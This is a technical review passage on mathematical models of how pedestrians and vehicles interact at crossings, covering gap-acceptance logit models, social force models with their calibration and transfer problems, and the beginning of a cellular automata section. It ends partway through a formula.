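# Models of pedestrian-vehicle interaction for autonomous vehicle planning: social forces, cellular automata, games and learned models

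## The crossing problem and the models used to solve it

A model of pedestrian-vehicle interaction describes mathematically how a pedestrian and a vehicle affect each other's movement when both are about to use the same piece of road. Researchers have studied crossing decisions since the 1950s, mostly to make streets safer. Developers of autonomous vehicles also need such models because their vehicles must act while the pedestrian at the kerb is still deciding whether to cross.

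Suppose a car is travelling at 36 km/h (10 metres per second) towards an unsignalised crossing, one without a traffic light, with or without zebra markings. A woman reaches the kerb when the car is 40 metres away, so at its present speed it will arrive in 4 seconds. Gorrini, Vizzari and Bandini (2016), in *Towards Modelling Pedestrian-Vehicle Interactions*, measured an average crossing speed of 1.35 metres per second for adults at a zebra crossing in Milan. At that speed she needs about 2.6 seconds to clear a lane 3.5 metres wide, so she has time to cross. But her decision depends on what she expects the car to do, and it determines whether the car has to brake. She may step out if the car slows early, taking that as an offer to let her cross, or wait if it holds its speed, in which case it didn't need to brake.

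### Between perception and motion planning

The software of an autonomous vehicle usually runs in steps. Perception turns sensor data into a picture of the surroundings and the vehicle's position in them. Prediction estimates where other road users will go. Decision-making picks a manoeuvre, such as slowing down, and path planning turns that manoeuvre into an exact trajectory. Crosato, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Social Interaction-Aware Dynamical Models and Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles*, place models of interaction in the steps after perception. The same pedestrian model can serve quite different purposes depending on which step engineers use it in.

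The model's simplest use is forecasting on board the vehicle. It takes data on a tracked pedestrian and predicts whether she will cross in front of the vehicle. This crossing prediction differs from her crossing intention, or wish to cross, because people who want to cross often wait. The planner then treats the prediction as given and steers or brakes accordingly.

A single forecast of what a pedestrian will do is a poor basis for choosing the vehicle's action. The planner needs to know how likely the pedestrian is to step out if the car brakes now, and how likely if it does not. In *Pedestrian Models for Autonomous Driving Part II*, Camara, Bellotto and colleagues (2020) use the term active control for models in which the vehicle's future actions and the pedestrian's predicted response depend on each other. They judged these models to be at an early stage, although trajectory prediction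 was already fairly well understood. A vehicle that ignores people's reactions to it risks the freezing robot problem, in which it stops making progress because every forward move looks unsafe.

The third use is in simulators, where virtual pedestrians walk in front of driving software under test. In these closed-loop tests, the model must generate behaviour moment by moment and react to the vehicle. A pedestrian in a replayed recording takes the same steps even if the car arrives two seconds later than it originally did. The driving simulator CARLA has its own walkers, but Wang, Ebel and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations* that software trained among unrealistic pedestrians may respond dangerously to real ones. They compiled ten crossing behaviours from field and laboratory studies, and most of the models they compared reproduce only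 some of them.

A model can forecast pedestrian behavior well and still be bad for planning. Suppose that in street recordings cars mostly slow down because somebody has already begun to cross. A model can forecast accurately by learning that slowing cars and crossing pedestrians occur together. But a planner that assumes the slowing causes the crossing will overestimate how many people it can get to cross by braking. Kalantari, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Who goes first?*, raise a similar concern about street data: nobody controls the starting conditions, so hidden traits of the people involved may affect both the situation and its outcome. For this reason, much of the work discussed below comes from laboratories.

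### What people do at the kerb

Most of the evidence concerns gap acceptance, a pedestrian's decision to cross in the time gap before the next vehicle. The main measure of that gap is time to arrival (TTA), the number of seconds a vehicle would need to reach the crossing point at its current speed.

Acceptance rises steeply with TTA, and this is the least disputed fact in the field. Petzoldt (2014), in *On the relationship between pedestrian gap acceptance and time to arrival estimates*, recounts street observations from 1955 in which about half of the pedestrians accepted a gap of 4 to 5 seconds and almost nobody accepted 2.5 seconds or less. Tian, Markkula and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining unsafe pedestrian road crossing behaviours using a Psychophysics-based gap acceptance model*, obtained much the same picture in a room-sized virtual reality laboratory. Sixty adults aged 19 to 34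 stood at a virtual kerb, watched two cars approach one behind the other at the same constant speed, and walked across between them if they felt safe. Over 4,270 valid trials they accepted the following shares of gaps:

| Time gap | 40 km/h (25 mph) | 48 km/h (30 mph) | 56 km/h (35 mph) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 s | 4.2% | 6.2% | 4.5% |
| 3 s | 23.6% | 26.1% | 27.7% |
| 4 s | 44.7% | 48.3% | 58.8% |
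| 5 s | 69.4% | 75.4% | 82.9% |

Some of these crossings were bad decisions. Of those who crossed in a 3-second gap, 80% to 91%, depending on the speed, had not reached the far pavement when the car arrived at the crossing point. The virtual cars could not hurt them, which may have made them bolder. Still, if a vehicle is programmed to expect people to cross only when they have time to finish, its predictions will sometimes be wrong.

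The table also shows that, from 3 seconds upwards, more people crossed in front of the faster car, although the time available was the same. Petzoldt found the same effect in students who watched video clips. They were as likely to cross as to wait at a gap of 3.57 seconds when the car was travelling at 30 km/h, and at 2.98 seconds when it was travelling at 50 km/h. He then had the same students estimate when each car would arrive. At equal TTA, they thought the faster car would arrive later than the slower one. When he replaced true TTA with each student's own estimate, the two thresholds were nearly equal, at 3.80 and 3.70 seconds. This suggests that people try to use time to decide whether to cross, but misjudge it.

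Tian and colleagues offer a different mechanism, visual looming, which is the rate at which the car's image grows in the eye. A later study, Tian, Markkula and colleagues, in *Deconstructing Pedestrian Crossing Decision-making in Interactions with Continuous Traffic*, gives a simple formula for it. For a car of width w at distance Z and speed v,

looming = wv / (Z² + w²/4).

At constant speed, Z equals v × TTA, so the expression is close to w / (v × TTA²) when the car is far away. Doubling the speed at the same TTA therefore halves the looming. For a car 1.95 metres wide and 4 seconds away, looming falls from about 0.012 radians per second at 36 km/h to 0.006 at 72 km/h, so the faster car looks less threatening. In the 2022 data, a model with looming as its only cue fitted better than one with speed and time gap as separate inputs, despite having one fewer parameter. This is decent evidence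 for looming, though it doesn't rule out that people convert what they see into a rough estimate of time.

The speed effect does not hold in all conditions. Lobjois and Cavallo (2007), in *Age-related differences in street-crossing decisions*, found it in all age groups when participants had to decide under a time constraint. Without the constraint, young participants accepted the same time gap at every speed, and only older ones accepted shorter gaps from faster cars. A meta-analysis by Theofilatos, Ziakopoulos and colleagues (2021), *To cross or not to cross?*, pooled models of crossings away from junctions and found instead that each unit of extra vehicle speed lowers the odds of crossing by 10%. These results may partly differ because the studies hold different things constant. At a fixed distance a faster car leaves less time, and Tian and colleagues' participants also crossed less often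 in front of faster cars when the distance was equal. A slow car on a real street may also be about to yield, whereas the cars in the virtual reality experiment never did. A model should therefore reproduce the rise in crossing with speed at equal TTA for cars that keep their speed, but the same effect may not appear in every set of street data.

Studies disagree on whether waiting makes pedestrians accept shorter gaps. The traditional view is that it does, because people grow impatient. *Wait or cross?* (2026) lists a field study from Babol, Iran, in which acceptance rose with waiting time, and the simulated pedestrians in *Intend-Wait-Cross* (2022) tolerate more risk the longer they wait. Yet in *A probabilistic model for pedestrian gap acceptance behavior at uncontrolled midblock crosswalks* (2021), the modelled chance of accepting a 3-second gap is about 42% higher after a 10-second wait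 than after a 30-second wait. Kalantari and colleagues also found that people crossed first less often after longer waits, but they measured waiting as the time since the previous trial, much of which participants did not spend looking for a gap. Theofilatos and colleagues found no significant effect.

Selection may reconcile these results. Cautious people turn down more gaps, so they make up a growing share of those still waiting after half a minute, and the average accepted gap rises even if each person is losing patience. Observations compared in *Predicting Pedestrian Crossing Behavior in Germany and Japan* (2024) are consistent with this. In Japan, the mean accepted gap grew from 6.1 to 6.4 seconds with longer waits, but pedestrians tended to make riskier choices after letting larger gaps pass. If selection is the explanation, waiting time is a poor input for a model. In their study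 of continuous traffic, Tian and colleagues instead use the history of gaps. Their simulated pedestrians are reluctant to take a gap that looks no safer than one they have already refused or than the next one.

### The logit model of gap acceptance

The standard way to turn such observations into a formula is the logit model. It gives the probability P that a pedestrian accepts a gap as

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−U)), with U = b₀ + b₁ × TTA + b₂ × W,

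where W is the waiting time and U, the utility, sums up how attractive crossing is compared with staying put. When U is zero the pedestrian is as likely to go as to wait. The three coefficients come from calibration, which means adjusting a model's parameters until its output matches observed behaviour. They have a handy interpretation in terms of odds, the probability of crossing divided by the probability of not crossing: each extra second of TTA multiplies the odds by exp(b₁).

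For example, if U = −4 + TTA, with waiting time left out, a 3-second gap gives U = −1 and P = 27%, a 4-second gap gives P = 50%, and a 5-second gap gives P = 73%. The coefficients are made up, but these probabilities are close to the 26%, 48% and 75% in the table's 48 km/h column. The fit is worse at 2 seconds, where the formula gives 12% and the measured share was 6%.

The model can also include waiting time, with a coefficient of magnitude 0.05 per second, about the size that Kalantari and colleagues estimated. After a 20-second wait, the probability of accepting a 5-second gap is then 88% if the coefficient is positive and 50% if it is negative. The dispute over impatience therefore matters a good deal for deciding whether a car should brake.

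Fitted values of b₁ vary with the setting and the statistical method. In the meta-analysis by Theofilatos and colleagues, the odds of crossing rise by a factor of 7.2 for each extra second of gap. Tian and colleagues got a factor of 3.5 from a simple regression on their participants' choices, and about 25 when they let the curve differ from person to person. Both of their estimates can be right, because each participant switches from waiting to going within a narrow range of gaps, but that range differs between people, so averaging over everyone gives a gentler slope. Much of a vehicle's uncertainty is therefore about which sort of person is waiting to cross.

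The formula uses the car's distance and speed at one instant and has no term for how the driver will respond once the pedestrian moves. For a car 30 metres away at 10 metres per second, TTA is 3 seconds and the illustrative model gives a 27% chance of crossing. At 5 metres per second from the same distance, TTA is 6 seconds and the chance is 88%. The result depends on the car's speed, but the model does not describe how a driver chooses that speed. A single smooth curve is also wrong for a car that is braking. Crosato and colleagues report that people facing a yielding vehicle tend to cross either early, while the gap is still large, or late, when the car has almost stopped.

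Researchers have long modelled both drivers and pedestrians. Himanen and Kulmala, in *An application of logit models in analysing the behaviour of pedestrians*, estimated the probability that a driver brakes or swerves and the probability that the pedestrian walks on. Kalantari and colleagues linked a driving simulator to a pedestrian laboratory so that 32 pairs of volunteers, one at the wheel and one on foot, could react to each other. Their logit model predicts who passes first. Removing the zebra markings lowered the pedestrian's odds of passing first about as much as shortening the time gap by 2.7 seconds. This effect combines the pedestrian's caution with the driver's reluctance to give way, and the model cannot separate them.

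The logit model also leaves out time. It assigns one probability to each gap but does not predict when within the gap the pedestrian sets off, or whether she hesitates or turns back. A simulator cannot simply reapply it at every time step, because redrawing a 27% chance every tenth of a second would make the virtual pedestrian step out within one second in 96% of cases. Evidence accumulation models address this by letting noisy impressions build up until they reach a threshold for action. *Knowing When to Move* (2026) reviews their applications to traffic.

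### Rule-based and data-driven models

Models of pedestrian-vehicle interaction fall into two broad groups, which *External Human-Machine Interface based on Intent Recognition* (Sun, Shi and colleagues, 2025) calls rule-based and data-driven. In a rule-based model, the designer specifies the model's form and fits a few parameters to data. The paper names three families of rule-based models. Social force models treat walking as the result of attraction to goals and repulsion from obstacles. Cellular automata divide the street into cells and move people and cars between them by local rules. Game models treat the pedestrian and driver as two players who each weigh what the other is likely to do.

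A data-driven model learns most of its behaviour from recordings or simulated trials. A classifier learns from labelled examples to sort new cases into categories, here "will cross" and "will not cross". In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions over many trials and receives a reward, a score that its designer has defined. It gradually changes its policy, the rule that maps its observations to its actions, to collect more reward.

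Sun and colleagues say that rule-based models are easy to interpret but miss much of the complexity of real behaviour, while data-driven models predict well but need large labelled datasets and often fail in unfamiliar situations. This is a fair rough guide, but the difference between the groups is one of degree. Engineers calibrate rule-based models too, and Sun and colleagues mention a game model whose parameters came from video of real crossings. The logit model could go in either group, since a designer chooses its inputs and its coefficients come from data. Wang and colleagues trained a pedestrian by reinforcement learning, but they wrote its reward by hand and gave it a reaction delay and limited eyesight.

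Sun and colleagues' classifier is close to the line between hand-built and learned models. They derived two quantities from the distances and speeds of the car and the pedestrian, then used a standard learning algorithm to find the boundary between people who go first and people who yield in 275 encounters from drone recordings of unsignalised intersections. The algorithm learned only three numbers from the data, and the classifier was correct in 95% of the pedestrian cases.

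## Social force models

A social force model calculates a pedestrian's path and how her speed changes as she crosses, whereas the logit model of gap acceptance gives only the probability that she will start to cross. It treats her as a point whose acceleration is the sum of several pushes and pulls, and uses that acceleration to update her velocity and position in small time steps. *Social force model for pedestrian dynamics* (Helbing and Molnár, 1995) set out the standard version for people on foot. Later researchers added cars, mostly to simulate shared spaces, which are streets without kerbs or lanes where pedestrians and vehicles negotiate priority.

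In Helbing and Molnár's model, a social force is a pedestrian's motivation to speed up, slow down or turn, rather than a physical push. They took the idea from the psychologist Kurt Lewin. They argued that people respond almost automatically to the situations they usually meet on foot, so an equation of motion can describe what they do. For new or complicated situations, they recommended models of decision-making instead. Crossing in front of a car is often such a situation.

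### The equation for one pedestrian

For a pedestrian with velocity v, the equation is

dv/dt = (v₀e − v)/τ + Σ f(people) + Σ f(obstacles) + Σ f(attractions) + random variation.

The first term accelerates the pedestrian towards her desired velocity. In it, e is the direction to the next point on her route, v₀ is her desired speed, and τ is the relaxation time, which sets how quickly she corrects a deviation. Helbing and Molnár used an average desired speed of 1.34 m/s and a relaxation time of 0.5 seconds. With these values, she starts from rest with an acceleration of about 2.7 m/s² and, if nothing is in her way, reaches 63% of her desired speed in half a second. A shorter relaxation time makes her walk more aggressively.

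The next two terms are repulsive forces. A pedestrian keeps away from other people because being close to strangers is uncomfortable, and from walls and kerbs because she might hurt herself on them. Each force weakens exponentially with distance. The zone she avoids around another person is an ellipse, stretched in the direction that person is walking because they need room for their next step.

Attractions, such as friends, street artists or shop windows, pull a pedestrian towards them, and the pull weakens as she loses interest. People and attractions outside a 200-degree field of view have half their normal effect. The random term covers chance deviations and ties, for example when passing an obstacle on the left is as good as passing it on the right.

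In Helbing and Molnár's simulations, which left out attractions and random variation, pedestrians walking in opposite directions formed lanes, and two opposing groups at a narrow door took turns passing through. Real crowds do both, and nobody had programmed either pattern. This is good evidence that the equation describes crowds, but much weaker evidence that it describes one person facing one car, because a simulated crowd can form realistic lanes even if the individual paths are wrong.

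### Strength and range

Most later work writes the size of the repulsion as

f = A·exp(−d/B),

where d is the gap between the two bodies. A is the strength, the acceleration at the moment of contact. B is the range, the distance over which the force falls to 37% of its value. If B is 2 metres, the force at 2 metres is 37% of A, and at 4 metres it is 14%.

Helbing and Molnár instead specified a potential, whose slope is the force. Their numbers convert to a strength of 7 m/s² and a range of 0.3 metres for a person standing still, with distance measured from that person's centre. A wall has a strength of 50 m/s² and a range of 0.2 metres, so simulated people can walk close to walls but hardly ever touch them.

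### Putting a car into the equation

A car needs a shape first. A circle large enough to enclose it would keep pedestrians much too far from its doors. Anvari, Bell and colleagues (2014), in *Long-range collision avoidance for shared space simulation based on social forces*, used an ellipse whose radius depends on the direction φ from which someone approaches:

r(φ) = w / √(1 − ε² cos²φ), with ε = √(l² − w²) / l,

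where l and w are half the car's length and half its width. A car 4.5 metres long and 1.8 metres wide has a radius of 2.25 metres towards the front and 0.9 metres towards the side. The gap d is then the distance between the two centres minus the radii of the car and the pedestrian.

They also multiplied the force by a directional factor, λ + (1 − λ)(1 + cos φ)/2, where φ is now the angle between the pedestrian's heading and the direction to the car. The factor is 1 for a car straight ahead of her and λ for a car directly behind. Cars follow a similar equation with their own desired speed and repulsions, but a driver reacts only to pedestrians within 30 degrees of the direction of travel.

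### Why a force based on distance acts too late

The usual exponential formula has a serious weakness when the obstacle moves fast. Suppose A is 5 m/s², B is 2 m, and a car approaches at 10 m/s. The third column below gives the force from the usual formula. The last column uses 5·exp(−T/2), which replaces distance with T, the time until the car arrives.

| Gap | Time until the car arrives | Force from distance | Force from time |
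|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 2 s | 0.0002 m/s² | 1.8 m/s² |
| 10 m | 1 s | 0.03 m/s² | 3.0 m/s² |
| 5 m | 0.5 s | 0.4 m/s² | 3.9 m/s² |

With the distance formula, the pedestrian hardly reacts until the car is half a second away. If we ignore her wish to keep walking and any change she makes to the gap, adding up the effect of the force over the whole approach gives a displacement of A(B/v)² by the time the car reaches her. This is 5 metres for a car travelling at 2 metres per second, but only 0.2 metres at 10 metres per second, which is much less than half the width of a car. The formula therefore produces less avoidance when the car is faster and more dangerous.

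A longer range does not solve the problem. With B at 10 metres, the force at 20 metres rises to a useful 0.7 m/s², but a parked car at that distance exerts the same force, so pedestrians would swerve away from every parked car. Anvari and colleagues found in earlier simulations that short-range forces made people take urgent detours far too often.

A formula based on time to collision distinguishes these cases. A car 20 metres away moving at 2 metres per second would take 10 seconds to reach the pedestrian, so it exerts a force of only 0.03 m/s². A parked car outside her path exerts no force because she will not collide with it.

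Petzoldt found, as did Tian and colleagues, that pedestrians accept the same time gap more readily when the car is faster. A force that depends only on arrival time would miss this effect, because it is equal for a fast car and a slow car with the same arrival time. The distance formula correctly gives the faster car the weaker force, since that car is further away, but it makes both forces negligible.

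### Predicting the collision

To use time, the model has to work out whether two paths will meet. If Δx is the pedestrian's position relative to the car and Δv is her velocity relative to it, and both continue unchanged, they will be closest after

t* = −(Δx · Δv) / |Δv|².

For example, if a car is 20 metres from the crossing point and approaching at 10 metres per second, and a pedestrian is 2.7 metres from the same point and walking towards it at 1.35 metres per second, the formula gives t* = 2 seconds and a distance of zero between them at that moment. If she immediately slows by 0.6 metres per second, she will be about 1.2 metres short of the centre of the car's path when it arrives. If she waits until half a second before the collision, she would have to change her speed by 2.4 metres per second to get the same clearance, so even stopping completely would not be enough.

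In 2014, Anvari and colleagues added a calculation that predicts how close two road users will come and when. They estimated each person's and each car's velocity from the previous 50 values so that a single stray step wouldn't distort the prediction. If the predicted distance is smaller than the two radii combined, and the encounter is soon enough, the program finds the smallest change in speed and direction that avoids contact and adds it to the equation as an extra force. In a simulated encounter, both the car and the pedestrian began to deviate much earlier than with ordinary forces.

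*Modelling shared space users via rule-based social force model* (Anvari, Bell and colleagues, 2015) incorporates this into a larger, three-layer model. The top layer plans the shortest route around fixed obstacles and divides it into intermediate targets. The middle layer applies the social forces and limits how sharply cars can turn. The bottom layer contains rules for resolving conflicts.

These rules largely determine who goes first, but descriptions of them differ. In the 2014 paper, the faster party accelerates and turns while the slower one brakes and turns, which usually favours the car. *A discrete choice model for solving conflict situations between pedestrians and vehicles* (Pascucci, Rinke and colleagues, 2017) describes a rule of Anvari's in which the faster party brakes or turns first, so the weaker one always has priority. In both descriptions, the same fixed rule applies to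 every encounter.

*Sub-Goal Social Force Model for Collective Pedestrian Motion Under Vehicle Influence* (Yang, Johora and colleagues, 2021) builds the anticipation into the force itself. The car always pushes a pedestrian sideways, out of its path, because a force pointing away from the car's centre would push someone in front of it further down the road, where the car would still reach her. The force has its full sideways strength alongside the car and in a zone ahead of it, then drops to zero over another half metre. The zone's length is the car's speed multiplied by a look-ahead time, calibrated at 2 seconds, so it extends 20 metres ahead of a car travelling at 10 metres per second and 4 metres ahead at 2 metres per second.

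The sub-goal in the title is a temporary destination. At each step, the simulated pedestrian considers about a hundred directions centred on her desired direction and picks the one closest to it that is free of people and cars. If none is free, she picks one that doesn't lead in front of the car. This lets her steer around a car before its sideways push takes effect.

### Adding decisions to the forces

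Even a force that acts early changes speed and direction gradually, whereas people at a kerb often act abruptly, for example by stopping or running. *Agent-Based Modeling for Predicting Pedestrian Trajectories Around an Autonomous Vehicle* (Prédhumeau, Mancheva and colleagues, 2022) therefore uses forces for distant encounters and a separate decision model for close ones. The behaviours come from videos and earlier field studies. In these, people moved aside when a car approached from the front or behind, but people crossing its path mostly kept walking straight and changed only their speed.

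Their simulated pedestrian goes through the following steps:

1. She works out when the car will enter a danger zone around her if it keeps its speed and she walks at her preferred speed. If this won't happen within the next 5 seconds, the ordinary forces apply.
2. If the car is coming from within 25 degrees of straight ahead or straight behind, she turns sharply out of its way.
3. If it is coming from the side, she judges who will arrive first from how the car moves across her view. When it drifts towards her back she will be first, and she runs. When it drifts towards her front the car will be first, and she stops.
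4. If the drift is slower than 0.1 radians per second, she hesitates. She steps back if she had already stopped and keeps running if she was running. Otherwise she chooses at random between running and stopping.

The model implements the pedestrian's decision by changing the forces on her. To make her stop, for example, it reverses the force that normally drives her forward. She then keeps to her decision until she has left a wider risk zone around the car.

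Prédhumeau and colleagues tested a social force model with and without an added decision model on four encounters that they had kept out of the calibration. Each encounter involved eight people and a golf cart, and they simulated each one 20 times. With forces alone, 14 of the 640 simulated pedestrians collided with the cart, compared with one when the decision model was added. The decision model also improved predictions of how close people would come to the cart in three of the four encounters. But after 5 seconds, the errors in position, speed and heading did not differ significantly between the two models. The comparison somewhat favours the decision model, since the researchers tuned it by systematic search but set the vehicle's force by hand.

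### Calibration and its errors

To find the parameters of a social force model, researchers simulate recorded encounters repeatedly with different values. They usually measure fit by the average displacement error, the mean distance between the simulated and real pedestrian at the same moment. Many search for the best values with a genetic algorithm, which keeps the best parameter sets from each round, mixes and randomly alters them, and tests the results in the next.

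Yang and colleagues did this with three sets of recordings: 199 pedestrian paths from a shared street beside a railway station in Hamburg, 208 from staged encounters with a vehicle in Ohio, and 584 from a university campus in Dalian, China. The table gives the average displacement error, scaled to 5 seconds of walking, and the share of the simulated path that overlaps the vehicle.

| Model | Hamburg | Ohio | Dalian |
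|---|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 0.90 m, 2.3% | 0.38 m, 2.0% | 0.31 m, 2.6% |
| Ordinary social force | 0.90 m, 0.9% | 0.46 m, 0.3% | 0.54 m, 0.9% |
| Sub-goal social force | 0.85 m, 0.2% | 0.41 m, 0.1% | 0.60 m, 0.5% |

In the constant velocity model, pedestrians walk straight to their destination and ignore the car. It has the smallest error in two of the three places, but Yang and colleagues rejected it because its pedestrians walk through the car most often. The comparison favors this model because they gave every model the pedestrian's average walking speed and a destination beyond the end of her recorded path, neither of which a vehicle on the road would know.

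A useless prediction can therefore have a low displacement error. In an example from Prédhumeau and colleagues, a real pedestrian stops to let a car pass. A simulated pedestrian who walks into the car ends up closer to the real pedestrian than one who runs across safely, and so gets the better score. Prédhumeau and colleagues recommend also comparing how close pedestrians come to the car and how often they collide with it.

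The fitted ranges are short. Yang and colleagues' sideways force falls to 37% of its initial strength within about 0.28 metres. In *On Intercultural Transferability and Calibration of Heterogeneous Shared Space Motion Models*, Johora and Müller (2021) found a range of 0.2 metres for the force between a pedestrian and a car, half the range they found between two pedestrians. In both models, other parts handle the car while it is still far away, and the original repulsion mostly prevents contact at the last moment.

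Calibration may also fail to identify a single best set of parameter values. Prédhumeau and colleagues tested all 486 combinations of a few values for five parameters, and the best combination differed across three subsets of their training encounters. The margin of the danger zone was 0.2, 0.45 or 0.7 metres, and a pedestrian who had decided to stop did so 3, 2 or 1 seconds before the conflict. These values span the whole range tested, yet the errors on new encounters were fairly similar, at 1.52, 1.25 and 1.58 metres. The difference matters for planning because a car moving at 4 metres per second would be about 12 metres from the danger zone when the pedestrian stops if the value is 3 seconds, but only about 4 metres away if it is 1 second.

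Yang and colleagues' search returned a look-ahead time of exactly 2.00 seconds in all three places. It more likely hit the edge of the range they had allowed than found a constant of human behaviour.

Prédhumeau and colleagues see their result more favourably. The parameter set they chose was close to the values they had earlier picked by hand, and its error on four further encounters was 1.39 metres, not much worse than before. This is a fair defence if the aim is to predict typical paths, but it doesn't show that any single parameter measures something real about pedestrians, such as when they stop.

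### Transfer between places

Parameters calibrated on one street work less well on another. In *Calibration and validation of a shared space model*, Anvari, Bell and colleagues (2016) applied their model of New Road in Brighton to Exhibition Road in London, where cars are faster, more numerous and more separated from pedestrians. They recalibrated it with London data and concluded that people's willingness to share a street depends on its layout and traffic.

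Johora and Müller combined social forces with a game for resolving conflicts, calibrated the model on encounters from the street in Hamburg, and also tested it on encounters from the campus in Dalian. The average pedestrian error was 1.70 metres over all 104 Hamburg encounters and 5.61 metres over 37 Dalian encounters. Drivers in Hamburg had often let pedestrians go first, while pedestrians in Dalian usually stopped or walked around the car unless they were at the front of the group. People in Dalian also kept smaller distances. Changing the model to reflect these habits reduced the Dalian error to 3.69 metres.

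They regard this as evidence that a model can be adapted to a new place with reasonable effort. But they found the differences by studying the Dalian recordings and then tested the revised model on the same recordings, so the improvement could be smaller on a third street. They also had to change the formulas for how people value each outcome, so adjusting the force parameters alone would not have been enough.

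Prédhumeau and colleagues' model transferred better when they moved it from the car park in Ohio to one in Nantes without recalibration. Its average displacement error rose only from 0.89 to 1.21 metres, and its average error in walking speed from 0.43 to 0.48 metres per second. The average error in walking direction rose much more, from 12 to 31 degrees, as did the error in how close people came to the vehicle, from 0.71 to 1.93 metres. A vehicle needs to predict this distance to decide how closely it can pass. Prédhumeau and colleagues suggest that French pedestrians may keep different distances, or that people treat a full-sized Renault differently from a golf cart. In Nantes, the car's own sensors also missed some pedestrians, so the simulation left out people whom the others were avoiding.

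### Oscillation and overlapping bodies

A pedestrian who reacts to predicted collisions can oscillate. When she slows down, the model no longer predicts a collision and the force disappears. She then speeds up, and the predicted collision and the force return. Prédhumeau and colleagues avoid this by always predicting collisions with her preferred speed, not her current one. She also sticks to her decision until she has left the risk zone.

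Long time steps can also cause jerky movement. Yang and colleagues updated positions every half second. A pedestrian walking at 1.35 metres per second covers 0.68 metres in that time, more than twice the range of the model's sideways force, and so can go from almost no force to a very strong one in a single step. Shorter steps reduce this problem but require more computing.

Some hesitation is realistic, though, because people in the videos that Prédhumeau and colleagues used stopped, wavered and stepped back in front of cars. Their threshold of 0.1 radians per second controls how often this happens in the simulation. They chose the threshold by eye, watching simulated crossings until the behaviour looked right, so the simulated frequency of hesitation is not a measurement.

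Exponential repulsion does not prevent bodies from overlapping, because the force at zero distance is finite and other forces can cancel it. Helbing and Molnár acknowledged that an impenetrable core would be more realistic, but said it would not change their results because their simulated pedestrians always kept enough distance. Their argument holds for people who meet at walking speed, but not for cars. In Prédhumeau and colleagues' simulations with forces alone, the force that keeps friends together sometimes outweighed the repulsion from the car and pulled a group member into the car. Their decision model lets a pedestrian leave her group when a collision is imminent.

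Yang and colleagues note that stronger avoidance reduces overlap in the ordinary model but makes the paths less accurate. A model with fewer collisions is not always better, since real people sometimes step out without enough time to finish crossing, as Tian and colleagues' participants did. If simulated pedestrians always get out of the way in time, a vehicle can pass the test without ever having to brake for someone who misjudged the gap.

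### Waiting and negotiation

The basic equation cannot make a pedestrian wait for a gap. A pedestrian standing at the kerb has a forward drive of 2.7 m/s², and she stays there only if an equal force pushes her back. If a car's repulsive force has a strength of 5 m/s² and a range of 2 metres, it balances her drive when the car is about 1.25 metres away. If the car is any farther away, she walks into the road. A stronger or longer-range force would hold her back sooner, but it would also push her backwards as the car came closer. Similarly, in tests by Prédhumeau and colleagues, pedestrians simulated with forces alone could slow down for a car but slid instead of standing still.

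If a social force model bases a car's repulsive force only on distance, a stationary car exerts the same force whether it is parked or has stopped to let a pedestrian cross. A real pedestrian may take the stop as an invitation to cross, but in the simulation the car keeps pushing the pedestrian away.

Helbing and Molnár did not intend social forces to cover such choices, and most later models handle them in a separate layer. For example, *The Development of Modeling Shared Spaces to Support Sustainable Transport Systems* combines social forces with existing models of waiting pedestrians and discards any path that a person could not complete before impact.

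Pascucci and colleagues used a logit model for the layer and estimated its coefficients from 409 conflicts between a pedestrian and a vehicle, which they identified in half an hour of video from the Hamburg street. Vehicles had priority there, but drivers often gave way out of courtesy. In the model, a pedestrian can carry on, react cautiously by slowing down or turning aside, or react aggressively by cutting across more directly. A driver can carry on, brake or accelerate. Each side chooses separately, so both may give way at once, as people in shared spaces often do. But neither side anticipates the other's choice when making its own.

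Johora and Müller replaced the logit model with a game in which each side considers the other's response. The game correctly predicted 84% of pedestrian decisions in their Hamburg test encounters, but always predicting "continue" would have been right 90% of the time, because 52 of the 58 pedestrians continued walking. The data contain too few cases of people giving way to show whether the game captures negotiation.

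There is also little evidence on how simulated pedestrians respond when a car changes its behaviour for them. Yang and colleagues and Prédhumeau and colleagues both moved the car along its recorded path during calibration. Prédhumeau and colleagues did so deliberately, because when both sides adapt at once, it is hard to tell whether a pedestrian ran because of something the car did or would have run anyway. Their model does account for a car slowing down, because it recalculates the conflict at every step from the car's current speed. But it assumes each time that the car will keep that speed, so the simulated pedestrian cannot anticipate that a braking car is about to stop.

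## Cellular automata models

A cellular automaton divides the street into cells, and a pedestrian stays in her cell until a rule lets her leave it. Waiting and taking turns are therefore easy to program, whereas in a social force model a pedestrian stands still at the kerb only if the forces on her happen to cancel out. Cellular automaton simulations also run fast, but they represent individual encounters only coarsely.

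### Cells, states and rules

A cellular automaton is a grid of cells, each in one of a few possible states. The same rules apply to every cell and determine its next state from its current state and those of its neighbours, which the model also defines. John von Neumann introduced the idea in the 1950s in a theory of self-replicating machines (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2012, *Using Cellular Automata to Investigate Pedestrian Conflicts with Vehicles in Crosswalk*). In a street model, a cell is empty or contains a person or part of a car, and each car also has a speed.

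The designer must also choose an update order. In a parallel update, all agents choose their moves from the same snapshot and then move at once. In a sequential update, they move one after another, and each reacts to the moves already made. Suppose two cars stand in adjacent cells and the front one is about to drive off. In a parallel update, the rear car stays put because the cell ahead was full in the snapshot. In a sequential update that starts at the front, the rear car follows in the same time step.

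### The rule for cars

The standard rule for cars comes from Nagel and Schreckenberg (1992), in *A cellular automaton model for freeway traffic*. In the version that the Center for Parallel Computing describes in *The Nagel-Schreckenberg-Model*, cells are 7.5 metres long and a car's speed v is a whole number of cells per step, from zero to six. Kochi University of Technology's *eLecture : Discrete Models of Traffic Flow* sets out the four steps that every car goes through:

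1. Accelerate by one unit, up to the maximum: v becomes min(v_max, v + 1).
2. Brake if necessary: with g empty cells ahead, v becomes min(v, g).
3. Slow down at random: with probability R, v becomes max(0, v − 1).
4. Move forward v cells.

The second step prevents rear-end collisions. The third represents the small lapses of real drivers, and it can start a jam without any external cause. When one car slows at random, the car behind has to brake, and in dense traffic the disturbance travels backwards. As density rises, Nagel and Schreckenberg's simulated traffic changes from smooth flow to start-stop waves, as real motorway traffic does.

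### The rule for pedestrians

A pedestrian can go in more directions than a car. In the model that Burstedde, Klauck and colleagues (2001) present in *Simulation of pedestrian dynamics using a 2-dimensional cellular automaton*, she can stay where she is or move to any of the eight surrounding cells. The probability of choosing a particular cell is

p = N × M × D × S × (1 − n).

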